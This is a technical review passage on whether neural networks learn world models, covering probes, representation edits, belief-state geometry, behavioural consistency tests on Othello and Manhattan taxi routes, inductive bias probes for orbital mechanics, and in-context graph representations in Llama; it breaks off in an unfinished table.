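Board games have discrete states. For contrast, Brodjian and colleagues built Rayworld, a flat scene in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed. An observer casts 128 rays across the scene, and each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it hits neither. The network receives these rows of 128 numbers, one per time step, and predicts the next row. The simulator's state consists of eight numbers, the positions and velocities of the two discs. An edit moves one disc to a new place.

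A linear probe on the trained network recovered this state with a skill of 0.872, compared with 0.305 from the rows themselves. Yet the linear and gradient edits scored −0.10 and −0.16, while the inverse map, fitted to the same data, scored +0.59. After a linear edit, the probe's output matched the new position exactly, but the predicted row hardly changed.

To see why, the researchers applied the output layer to the activations after each layer. A rough version of the next row appeared after the third layer and most of the detail after the fifth. The inverse map began to work at the depth where the rough version appeared, and stopped improving around the fifth layer. The network therefore seems to produce a partly finished picture of the next row, which the remaining layers complete. The researchers hypothesize that the network shifts its recent rows to where the discs should appear next,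 without computing positions in the two-dimensional scene.

In a version with only five rays, the linear edit also worked better when the researchers labelled each disc by the rays it lights up instead of by its coordinates. Its score rose from +0.14 to +0.51. Some of this gain may come just from using categories, since evenly spaced categories that ignored the rays also helped on an eight-ray network, though less.

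The inverse map's success shows that one can control the network from the simulator's state, but not that the network represents that state. The control was also brief. In 32 trials, the index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step after the edit, because the network rereads the whole history at every step and the earlier rows still showed the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also rebuilt those rows to match.

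### The least a predictor must keep

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with a theory of prediction set out in Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001). Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal state predicts the future as well as the full history does, and that no simpler summary can do so.

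A small example comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A process repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle:

| Seen so far | What comes next in the cycle | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | the random bit | 1/2 | 0 |
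| 101 | the random bit | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | the 0 or the 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The histories 01 and 101 belong to the same causal state, so a predictor doesn't need to track which one occurred. The history 10 gives the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after that, so it belongs to a different state.

A simulator's state always contains enough to predict the future, but it may contain more than prediction needs. In Othello without flips, for example, the simulator stores a colour for every disc, though the occupied squares and the player to move already determine what can follow. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that under the standard rules, few summaries simpler than the board predict equally well. Distinctions that prediction doesn't need would be no more useful to a larger network.

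The theory accounts less well for the adjacent game without flips, where recolouring a disc usually changes the legal moves, so a predictor has to distinguish the original board from the recoloured one. Causal states specify which histories a network must tell apart, but not where or in what form it stores the difference, and an edit depends on both.

Brodjian and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction that a network must keep more of the simulator's state if it has to prepare for several possible futures. They changed Rayworld so that each row came from a different viewpoint, and the network had to process the current row before learning the next viewpoint. The step that predicted the next row could then read only the activations from that position. With eight rays, the linear edit's score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient edit's from −0.07 to +0.42. With 128 rays, the linear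 edit's score rose only from −0.02 to +0.20.

The gain disappeared when the predicting step could read the whole history, since the network could then select the relevant information after the viewpoint was given. Showing five fixed viewpoints at once also produced no gain, although it made the positions easier to decode. The experiments did not include a network with restricted reading and a fixed viewpoint, so the restriction itself may account for part of the gain. Ordinary transformers have no such restriction, which may be one reason they can work without a single summary of the state.

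### Beliefs about a hidden state

In the last row of the table above, the observer cannot tell where the process is in its cycle. The best available summary is a list of probabilities for the hidden states, called a belief state. The hidden states and their transitions form a hidden Markov model, in which each step emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. After token x, the belief η becomes

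η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, 1 is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the example, list the probabilities that the 0, the 1 or the random bit comes next. They start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), become (1/3, 0, 2/3) after a 1, and (1/2, 1/2, 0) after a further 0.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. They trained one on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the points by a different rule, so the set of beliefs that can occur is a fractal made up of three distorted copies of itself.

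A linear regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data held out from the regression. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which activation, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

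The fractal does not show that the network tracks more than the odds for the next token. For Mess3, those odds are a reversible linear transformation of the belief, so no linear probe can tell the two apart. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token odds (0.31). The beliefs could be read accurately only from all layers combined, not from any single layer.

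These experiments did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, so they are weaker evidence for a world model than the Othello edits. The theory also does not guarantee the result for a transformer, which can reread the history, whereas a recurrent network must carry everything it will need in its current state. A linear representation of the beliefs is not necessary either, since one transformer with hand-set weights predicts the second process perfectly without it.

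Listing a probability for every combination of hidden states soon becomes impractical. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process need only 10 in total. The trained network used about 10 dimensions and kept the five beliefs in separate, perpendicular parts of the residual stream. When the processes were not fully independent, networks still began with separate beliefs, although this made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only later in training.

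Pretrained language models also show this geometry when the process appears only in their prompts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Unlike the earlier study, this one also edited the models' representations. Replacing the represented belief in the later layers moved the models' predictions towards those that the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But because the belief contains the next-token odds, changing those odds alone might have produced the effect. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well.

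The evidence is weaker when the hidden state has only a slight influence on the text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering it at each token in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text represented the ideal belief about the active direction only partly, with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the readable belief therefore came from recognising the current direction in the text, and only a little from learning the ring structure.

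### Two sets of rules in one network

A predictor can also be uncertain about which rules apply. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games. They combined standard Othello with each of three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** when a move traps a line of three or more discs, only the two at the ends change colour.
- **DelFlank:** players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear from the board.
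- **Iago:** the rules are standard, but the tokens that name the squares are shuffled.

The networks predicted both games in each mixture almost perfectly. In the mixtures with NoMidFlip and DelFlank, editing the board in one game with a probe trained on the other worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. This suggests that these networks used a similar representation of the board for both games instead of storing two separate boards.

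The DelFlank result is surprising because the game uses adjacent placement, under which Brodjian and colleagues' linear edits fell short. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Discs can disappear in DelFlank, which makes its board harder to derive from the moves. The DelFlank network had also learned standard Othello, and the researchers applied each edit at all eight layers instead of one.

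Shuffling the tokens tests whether the board representation depends on the names of the squares. In the Iago mixture, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than chance. Rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotation alone produces some agreement, because 512 dimensions leave plenty of freedom to line up 192 directions, and even randomly shuffled probes reached 0.68 after rotation. But 0.98 is well above that baseline, so the network had arranged the two boards in nearly the same way.

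The researchers then fitted a single rotation to the activations themselves. They gave the network a standard game, rotated its activations at one layer, and compared its output with the correct moves in Iago. The predictions were nearly perfect at every layer except the last. Without the rotation, they were far worse than random guessing.

### When a list of moves fits both games

Some move sequences are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction averages the two games' next-move probabilities, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose both games are equally likely, standard Othello allows eight moves, NoMidFlip allows ten, and seven are legal in both. Each shared move should get a probability of ½ × ⅛ + ½ × ⅒, or 11.25%. The move legal only in standard Othello should get 6.25%, and each of the three legal only in NoMidFlip should get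 5%.

The network uses mostly the same board representation for both games, but has separate representations where the boards conflict. By the last layer, the more often a square differed between the two boards, the more its probe directions differed (R² = 0.95). Squares that rarely differed had almost the same directions in both games.

Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit that selects the rules. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal about the squares on which the boards disagree. One attention head in layer 5 passes it on, and that layer's MLP processes it further. To test the circuit, the researchers measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to those legal in standard Othello. The share was 0.48 without steering. Steering the circuit towards standard Othello raised it to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip cut it to 0.01. Steering the next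 most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

This circuit would be hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. Removing it lowered the probability given to legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

Move lists that are legal in both DelFlank and standard Othello become extremely rare as they get longer. A set of 20 million random DelFlank games should include about 19,500 that are legal in standard Othello up to move 5, and at most one that stays legal beyond move 12. On longer lists that were legal in both games, probes in layer 5 read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. By that layer, the network was largely following standard Othello and had not kept an accurate DelFlank board. Steering in layer 5 no longer changed which game it followed, but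 steering in layers 2 and 3 did. Steering in layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe to 77%, so the network could still recover part of that board if steered early enough.

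## Behavioural tests of whether a model has learned its world

Behavioural tests check whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single underlying world. Unlike probes and edits, they don't require access to the network's activations. A network may choose legal moves almost every time and still respond differently to the same position depending on which moves led to it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of this kind. The tests apply to any world that works like a finite-state automaton, where each legal token leads from one state to the next. For a taxi following directions on a street map, the state is the current intersection and the destination. Each token is a direction such as "north", and a direction is illegal if no street leaves the intersection that way.

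### The compression and distinction tests

For example, suppose a street has five positions, numbered from left to right, and a walker can move left (L), move right (R) or stay. The walker starts at position 1 and cannot step off either end.

The sequences R and RRL both lead to position 2, so the same continuations are legal after each. The compression test samples continuations the model accepts after one sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other.

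The sequences R and RR lead to positions 2 and 3. Any one move is legal from both positions, so looking one move ahead can't tell them apart. The continuation LL can, because it is legal from position 3 but not from position 2. The distinction test uses the shortest continuations that separate two states in this way. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

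The tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which guarantees that any two states of a minimal automaton differ in at least one legal continuation, though this continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem this poses for checking only the next move, using a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always assigns each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, but its distinction recall is zero.

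Trained models give every token some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%. To test compression, they sample 30 complete continuations, and the model fails on a pair of sequences if any token in any continuation falls below the threshold.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of directions, but not the intersections along the way. The researchers generated the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths with street lengths altered to mimic traffic, and as random walks.

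| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest path for 97% of new origins and destinations. All three models therefore scored very well on the older measures. The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but it failed the compression test for half of the states. It scored 100% when the researchers compared only the next token after each pair of routes.

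Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 rides generated by the random-walk model. Their algorithm added a false street only when the real streets could not account for a ride. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they instead added random errors to correct rides, at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

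The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. Without detours, the shortest-path model produced valid rides 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns at random, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model produced valid rides 97% of the time with half its turns replaced at random, and 74% with three quarters replaced. That 74% fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn the model ranked lowest.

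Of the two published Othello networks, the one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Replacing 10% of moves with random legal ones cut the championship network's share of valid games from 100% to 5%. The random-game network stayed at 96% or higher at every rate of replacement, even when the replacements were its lowest-ranked moves.

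The championship network's compression score needs careful interpretation, because two openings that reach the same board may come from players of different strength or style. Even an ideal predictor of human games might therefore expect different moves after each. The detour result is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on whether the network's later moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models available in 2024 on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which gave it different clues with the same implications.

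### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and found a largely accurate map. They computed a vector for each intersection from the average activation there, then compared new activations with these vectors to identify the current intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

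They also showed that the model uses this information. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then subtracted the vector for its intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The model chose the correct move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases with the vectors of random intersections. Another part of the activations, which they call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model's moves stayed legal, but it was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

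Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between the model's vectors for intersections. The model has vectors for more than 4,500 intersections, and 90% of their variance lies in only 244 dimensions. The vector for the current intersection is usually the most active, but its signal weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The vector for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real location. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map.

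In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers inspected, the activations after both routes identified the correct shared intersection, even though the model failed the test on 94 of the pairs. The failures arose later, along the sampled continuations. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low compression score therefore does not show that the model places the taxi at different intersections after the two routes.

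As a final check, they added the vector for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful rides with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The gains support their explanation, but much of the compression failure remains. Unusual destinations can't explain all of it either, since Vafa and colleagues obtained similar maps when they sampled origins and destinations as in training.

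For the other two taxi models, the internal evidence agrees with the behavioural tests. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. The earlier probes identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time in both models, but they used a different method and averaged over examples instead of counting intersections, so the figures are not directly comparable.

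### Training a model to summarise its history

Because a transformer can attend to earlier steps in a route, two routes to the same intersection may produce different activations, even in a model that predicts the next turn well.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next token and also to make its next final-layer vector predictable from the current vector and the next token. The second objective was meant to encourage a more compact summary of the history. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, each vector contains everything in the history that matters for the future.

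Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk taxi models, one trained with this method and one without. The method raised a probe's accuracy at predicting the intersection after each move from 81.9% to 94.8%. This more accurate internal map made little difference to behaviour, with compression rising only from 0.523 to 0.556 and success with detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improved compression on the taxi task, and that a further training term made models more robust to detours.

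### The inductive bias probe

The tests so far examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a model learns when researchers adapt it to a new task. A few examples don't determine the outputs for all other inputs, so every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others. They argue that a model that has learned the world behind its data should extrapolate according to that world's states.

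Their inductive bias probe, despite its name, does not read activations. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 input sequences with the labels of their states.
3. Record the fine-tuned model's labels for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different random labellings.

Suppose position 2 on the five-position street has label 1 in one data set. A model that extrapolates by position and has learned this label from the sequence R should also give label 1 to RRL. Over many data sets, it should give positions 2 and 3 the same label no more often than chance.

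Two scores measure this. Let φ(X) be the state that sequence X leads to, and m_D(X) the label that the model gives X after fine-tuning on data set D. Then

R-IB = P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) )

where P is the probability over random data sets and pairs of sequences. R-IB measures whether the model respects state, by treating sequences with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. A model that gives every sequence the same label gets a perfect R-IB, so both scores are necessary. The researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

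The table gives results for the five-position street, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, and for Othello. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random initial weights | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

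All the pretrained networks chose legal moves at least 99% of the time. On the lattice, the transformer did worse than the LSTM and the other networks that keep a running state, as expected if attention removes the need for a compact summary. In Othello, pretraining lowered the transformer's D-IB and did not raise its R-IB.

Another of their experiments had a more favourable result. They fine-tuned the Othello networks to compute simple facts about the board, such as which colour has more discs. On this task the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so pretraining had clearly taught it something useful about the board. Random labels may be a poor way to detect such learning, because a network that represents each square separately would tend to give similar boards similar labels, which lowers D-IB.

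### Boards grouped by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues next investigated what the networks were using to extrapolate instead of the full state. They fine-tuned an Othello network to output the board and found that even when the board was incorrect, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

They then split D-IB by whether the two states in a pair allow the same next moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 on different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves. In both Othello and the lattice, all five kinds of network they tested were more likely to confuse states that allow the same next moves.

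Training on the next token naturally leads to this, although an ideal predictor would still need to distinguish boards with the same legal moves if their later continuations differ. Such boards may also resemble each other in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

A model that groups states by their legal moves may still have a detailed world model. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, but the model still tells them apart. They argue that the grouping makes the model more robust, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal and it can use its record of recent positions to recover.

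### The dispute over planetary orbits

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe tests whether a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits also learns the force behind them. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented by the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

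The probe involved fine-tuning the model on small data sets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. According to Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

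F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find the law the model was following, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a simple predictor the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

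The researchers conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas show that its force predictions were poor, but they are weaker evidence that it was following any law, since symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions have no consistent pattern.

#### Other design choices

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, and the trained model recovered their order only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model can't compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

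Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. The researchers call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one.

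A little mechanics shows why a short context favours force. If r_t is the planet's position at step t and Δt is the time between steps, the next position is approximately

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(r_t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms come straight from the input, so acceleration is the main thing left to compute. In this data set, the star's gravity was also the same in every system. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass, which two positions alone could not reveal.

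The Keplerian model predicted better over long periods. An ellipse and a position on it determine a planet's path, so a model can represent an orbit well without representing force. To predict force after fine-tuning, such a model must convert its description of the orbit into one of force. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe or edit the representations, so their results show that force is present in their short-context model, but not that the model would apply it to a new task.

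#### What fine-tuning measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a model by fine-tuning it may destroy the representation being measured, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input and 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

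Fine-tuning had mainly altered the deeper layers, where speed and distance became harder to read while mass stayed readable. Symbolic regression on the probe's output recovered Newton's law only approximately, finding a term proportional to 1/r² and an extra term that does not belong in the law.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That can't explain the whole failure, because Vafa and colleagues got their wrong formulas after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with varied masses.

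Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues' best pretrained network predicted the physics of a simulated supernova poorly, and linear probes recovered the energy with correlations of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new data.

The two sides partly measure different things. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a data set and returns a predictor, and they test how that algorithm extrapolates. Their negative result matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a model to a new scientific problem, but it is not good evidence that the pretrained network lacks information about force. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains this information, but their probe does not show that the network uses it.

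### Why a model can pass a probe and fail these tests

Suppose that a network's activation after a taxi ride is

h = s + u

where s depends only on the taxi's current state and u depends on the route it took. Researchers train a probe to report the intersection, so the probe can learn to ignore u. The later layers may not ignore it. If u changes the probability of a later turn enough, the network fails the compression test even though the probe reads s perfectly.

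Probe accuracy is an average over many positions, whereas in a behavioural test one illegal turn makes the whole ride invalid. If errors were independent and occurred on one turn in a thousand, about 10% of 100-turn rides would contain at least one. Behavioural tests may also put the network in situations that are rare in the data used to evaluate probes, as detours do.

A network can also fail because of fine-tuning. The probe's training labels give the state directly, but an inductive bias probe uses random labels, and the network can fit 100 examples with any features it has. These may be parts of u or a coarser property, such as the set of legal moves. A network can therefore have the state available and still not rely on it when it learns something new.

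### Whether better world models improve later training

If the state does help with new tasks, training a model to represent it should improve the model's later performance. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained transformers to take a scrambled cube and output the moves that solve it. Some models trained only on moves, while others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either beforehand or at the same time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving cubes.

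On the standard 3×3×3 cube, they solved these shares of test scrambles within three moves of the shortest solution:

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

The models that had learned to predict colours also had more accurate linear probes, and edits to their internal representation of the cube changed their moves more reliably. Gupta and colleagues also varied only the amount of colour prediction, training 41 models for each size of cube. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when they left out the models with the lowest probe accuracy, which had barely trained on colours. When colour prediction and move prediction shared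 a fixed amount of data, the best split after longer training gave only about an eighth of the data to colours.

These results don't isolate the world model as the cause. Predicting colours gives the network many more training signals per sequence, which could improve it in other ways. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) separates the two explanations for agents in two interactive text environments. It compares training on correct observations with training on mismatched observations and on random rewards. The correct observations greatly improved the agents' predictions but made much less difference to how well they performed their tasks. Gupta and colleagues did not run an equivalent control with incorrect colours.

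## Where the map-like geometry comes from when a prompt walks a graph

The taxi and orbit models learned about their worlds during training. A pretrained language model that reads a random walk can learn the graph only from its prompt, yet after enough steps its internal vectors for the words form a map of the graph. Several teams have reproduced this result in Llama-3.1-8B, but they disagree about whether the model uses the map to predict the next word or produces it as a side effect of copying.

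### A grid in the activations

In the main experiment by Park and colleagues, the prompt is a random walk over 16 unrelated words arranged on a 4-by-4 grid. They averaged the activations for each word over its occurrences among the 50 most recent words, which gave 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. To plot these, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A word's coordinates along the first two directions give its position in the plot.

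As the prompt grew longer, the picture came to resemble the grid, most clearly in the later layers. The outer parts of the picture looked squeezed, which Park and colleagues attributed to the walker visiting the edges less often than the centre. They found similar pictures in four other models from the Llama and Gemma families.

They also placed words on a ring and used a prompt of random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on nearly opposite sides, as on the ring.

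The days of the week were a harder case, because language models already represent them as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the days in a shuffled order around a new ring. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. Even so, the model's predictions shifted from calendar neighbours to neighbours on the new ring once the prompt contained enough pairs.

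### Does the map come before the predictions?

To measure how well the vectors match a graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each edge twice. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors, but it would also be zero if all the words had the same vector. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with standardised vectors, which rule this out, and got similar but noisier results.

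The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the graph's structure and that this allows it to predict valid steps. They suggest that the model in effect minimises the energy as it processes the prompt.

A theorem supports this. The lowest-energy coordinates that don't collapse to a single point change as gradually as possible from neighbour to neighbour, and people often use them to draw graphs. If the model's vectors minimise the energy without collapsing, PCA must recover these coordinates. The measured components matched them with cosine similarities of about 0.95 on the grid, 0.93–0.94 on the ring and 0.75 on a honeycomb.

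Park and colleagues also argued that copying could not explain the model's accuracy. On a 50-node ring and a 25-node grid, they compared the model with two hypothetical copiers, one that succeeds once the current word has already occurred once and one that needs two occurrences. Neither copier's accuracy curve matched the model's, which rose slowly at first and then much faster, with the change coming later for larger graphs. But this rules out only copying that works perfectly after one or two occurrences. A circuit that gives the copied word more probability with each repetition would follow a different curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses similar reference curves only to mark when copying becomes possible.

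Park and colleagues found more direct evidence in a small causal test. They took the activation at the last word and changed its first two coordinates to those of another word, leaving the rest alone. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit. On the ring, the figures were 61% and 20%. Changing a third coordinate as well raised the rate to 68% on the grid and 77% on the ring. They call this a strong but incomplete causal relationship.

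### Copying without a map

The blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) proposes that the model doesn't need a map, because an induction circuit always recalls a valid next step in a random walk. Once a word has occurred several times, the circuit can spread probability over the different words that followed it.

The post tests this by removing attention heads. It ranks all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by their induction and previous-token scores, then sets the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero. The table gives the approximate accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid after a long prompt:

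| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.2. As the prompt grew, accuracy rose more slowly without the top induction heads and stopped rising without the top previous-token heads.

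Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible in the picture, but removing the top 32 previous-token heads broke it up. The first result counts against the view that the map produces the predictions, because the model still had its map yet predicted badly. However, the previous-token heads could still build the map and the induction heads read it, since removing the induction heads would then also leave the map intact.

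The abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* states that these circuits can fully explain the model's performance. The ablations support the weaker claim that the heads are important. Accuracy stayed above chance without them, which could be due to lower-ranked induction heads or another mechanism.

### Neighbour mixing on a ring of eight

If the model only copies, there has to be another reason for the grid. The post finds one in the previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each position. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. The average vector for a word therefore contains the word's own vector and roughly the average of its neighbours' vectors:

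ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j in N(i)} e_j

where e_i is the original vector for word i and N(i) is the set of its neighbours. The post applied this step once to 16 random vectors. PCA showed no structure before the step and a clear 4-by-4 grid after it.

A ring of eight words is small enough to work through by hand. Give each word a vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, so that the squared distance between any two words is 2. After mixing, word 1 has the vector e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₈, and word 2 has e₂ + ½e₁ + ½e₃. Subtracting one from the other leaves

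½e₁ + ½e₈ − ½e₂ − ½e₃

which has a squared length of 4 × ¼ = 1. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Steps apart on the ring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
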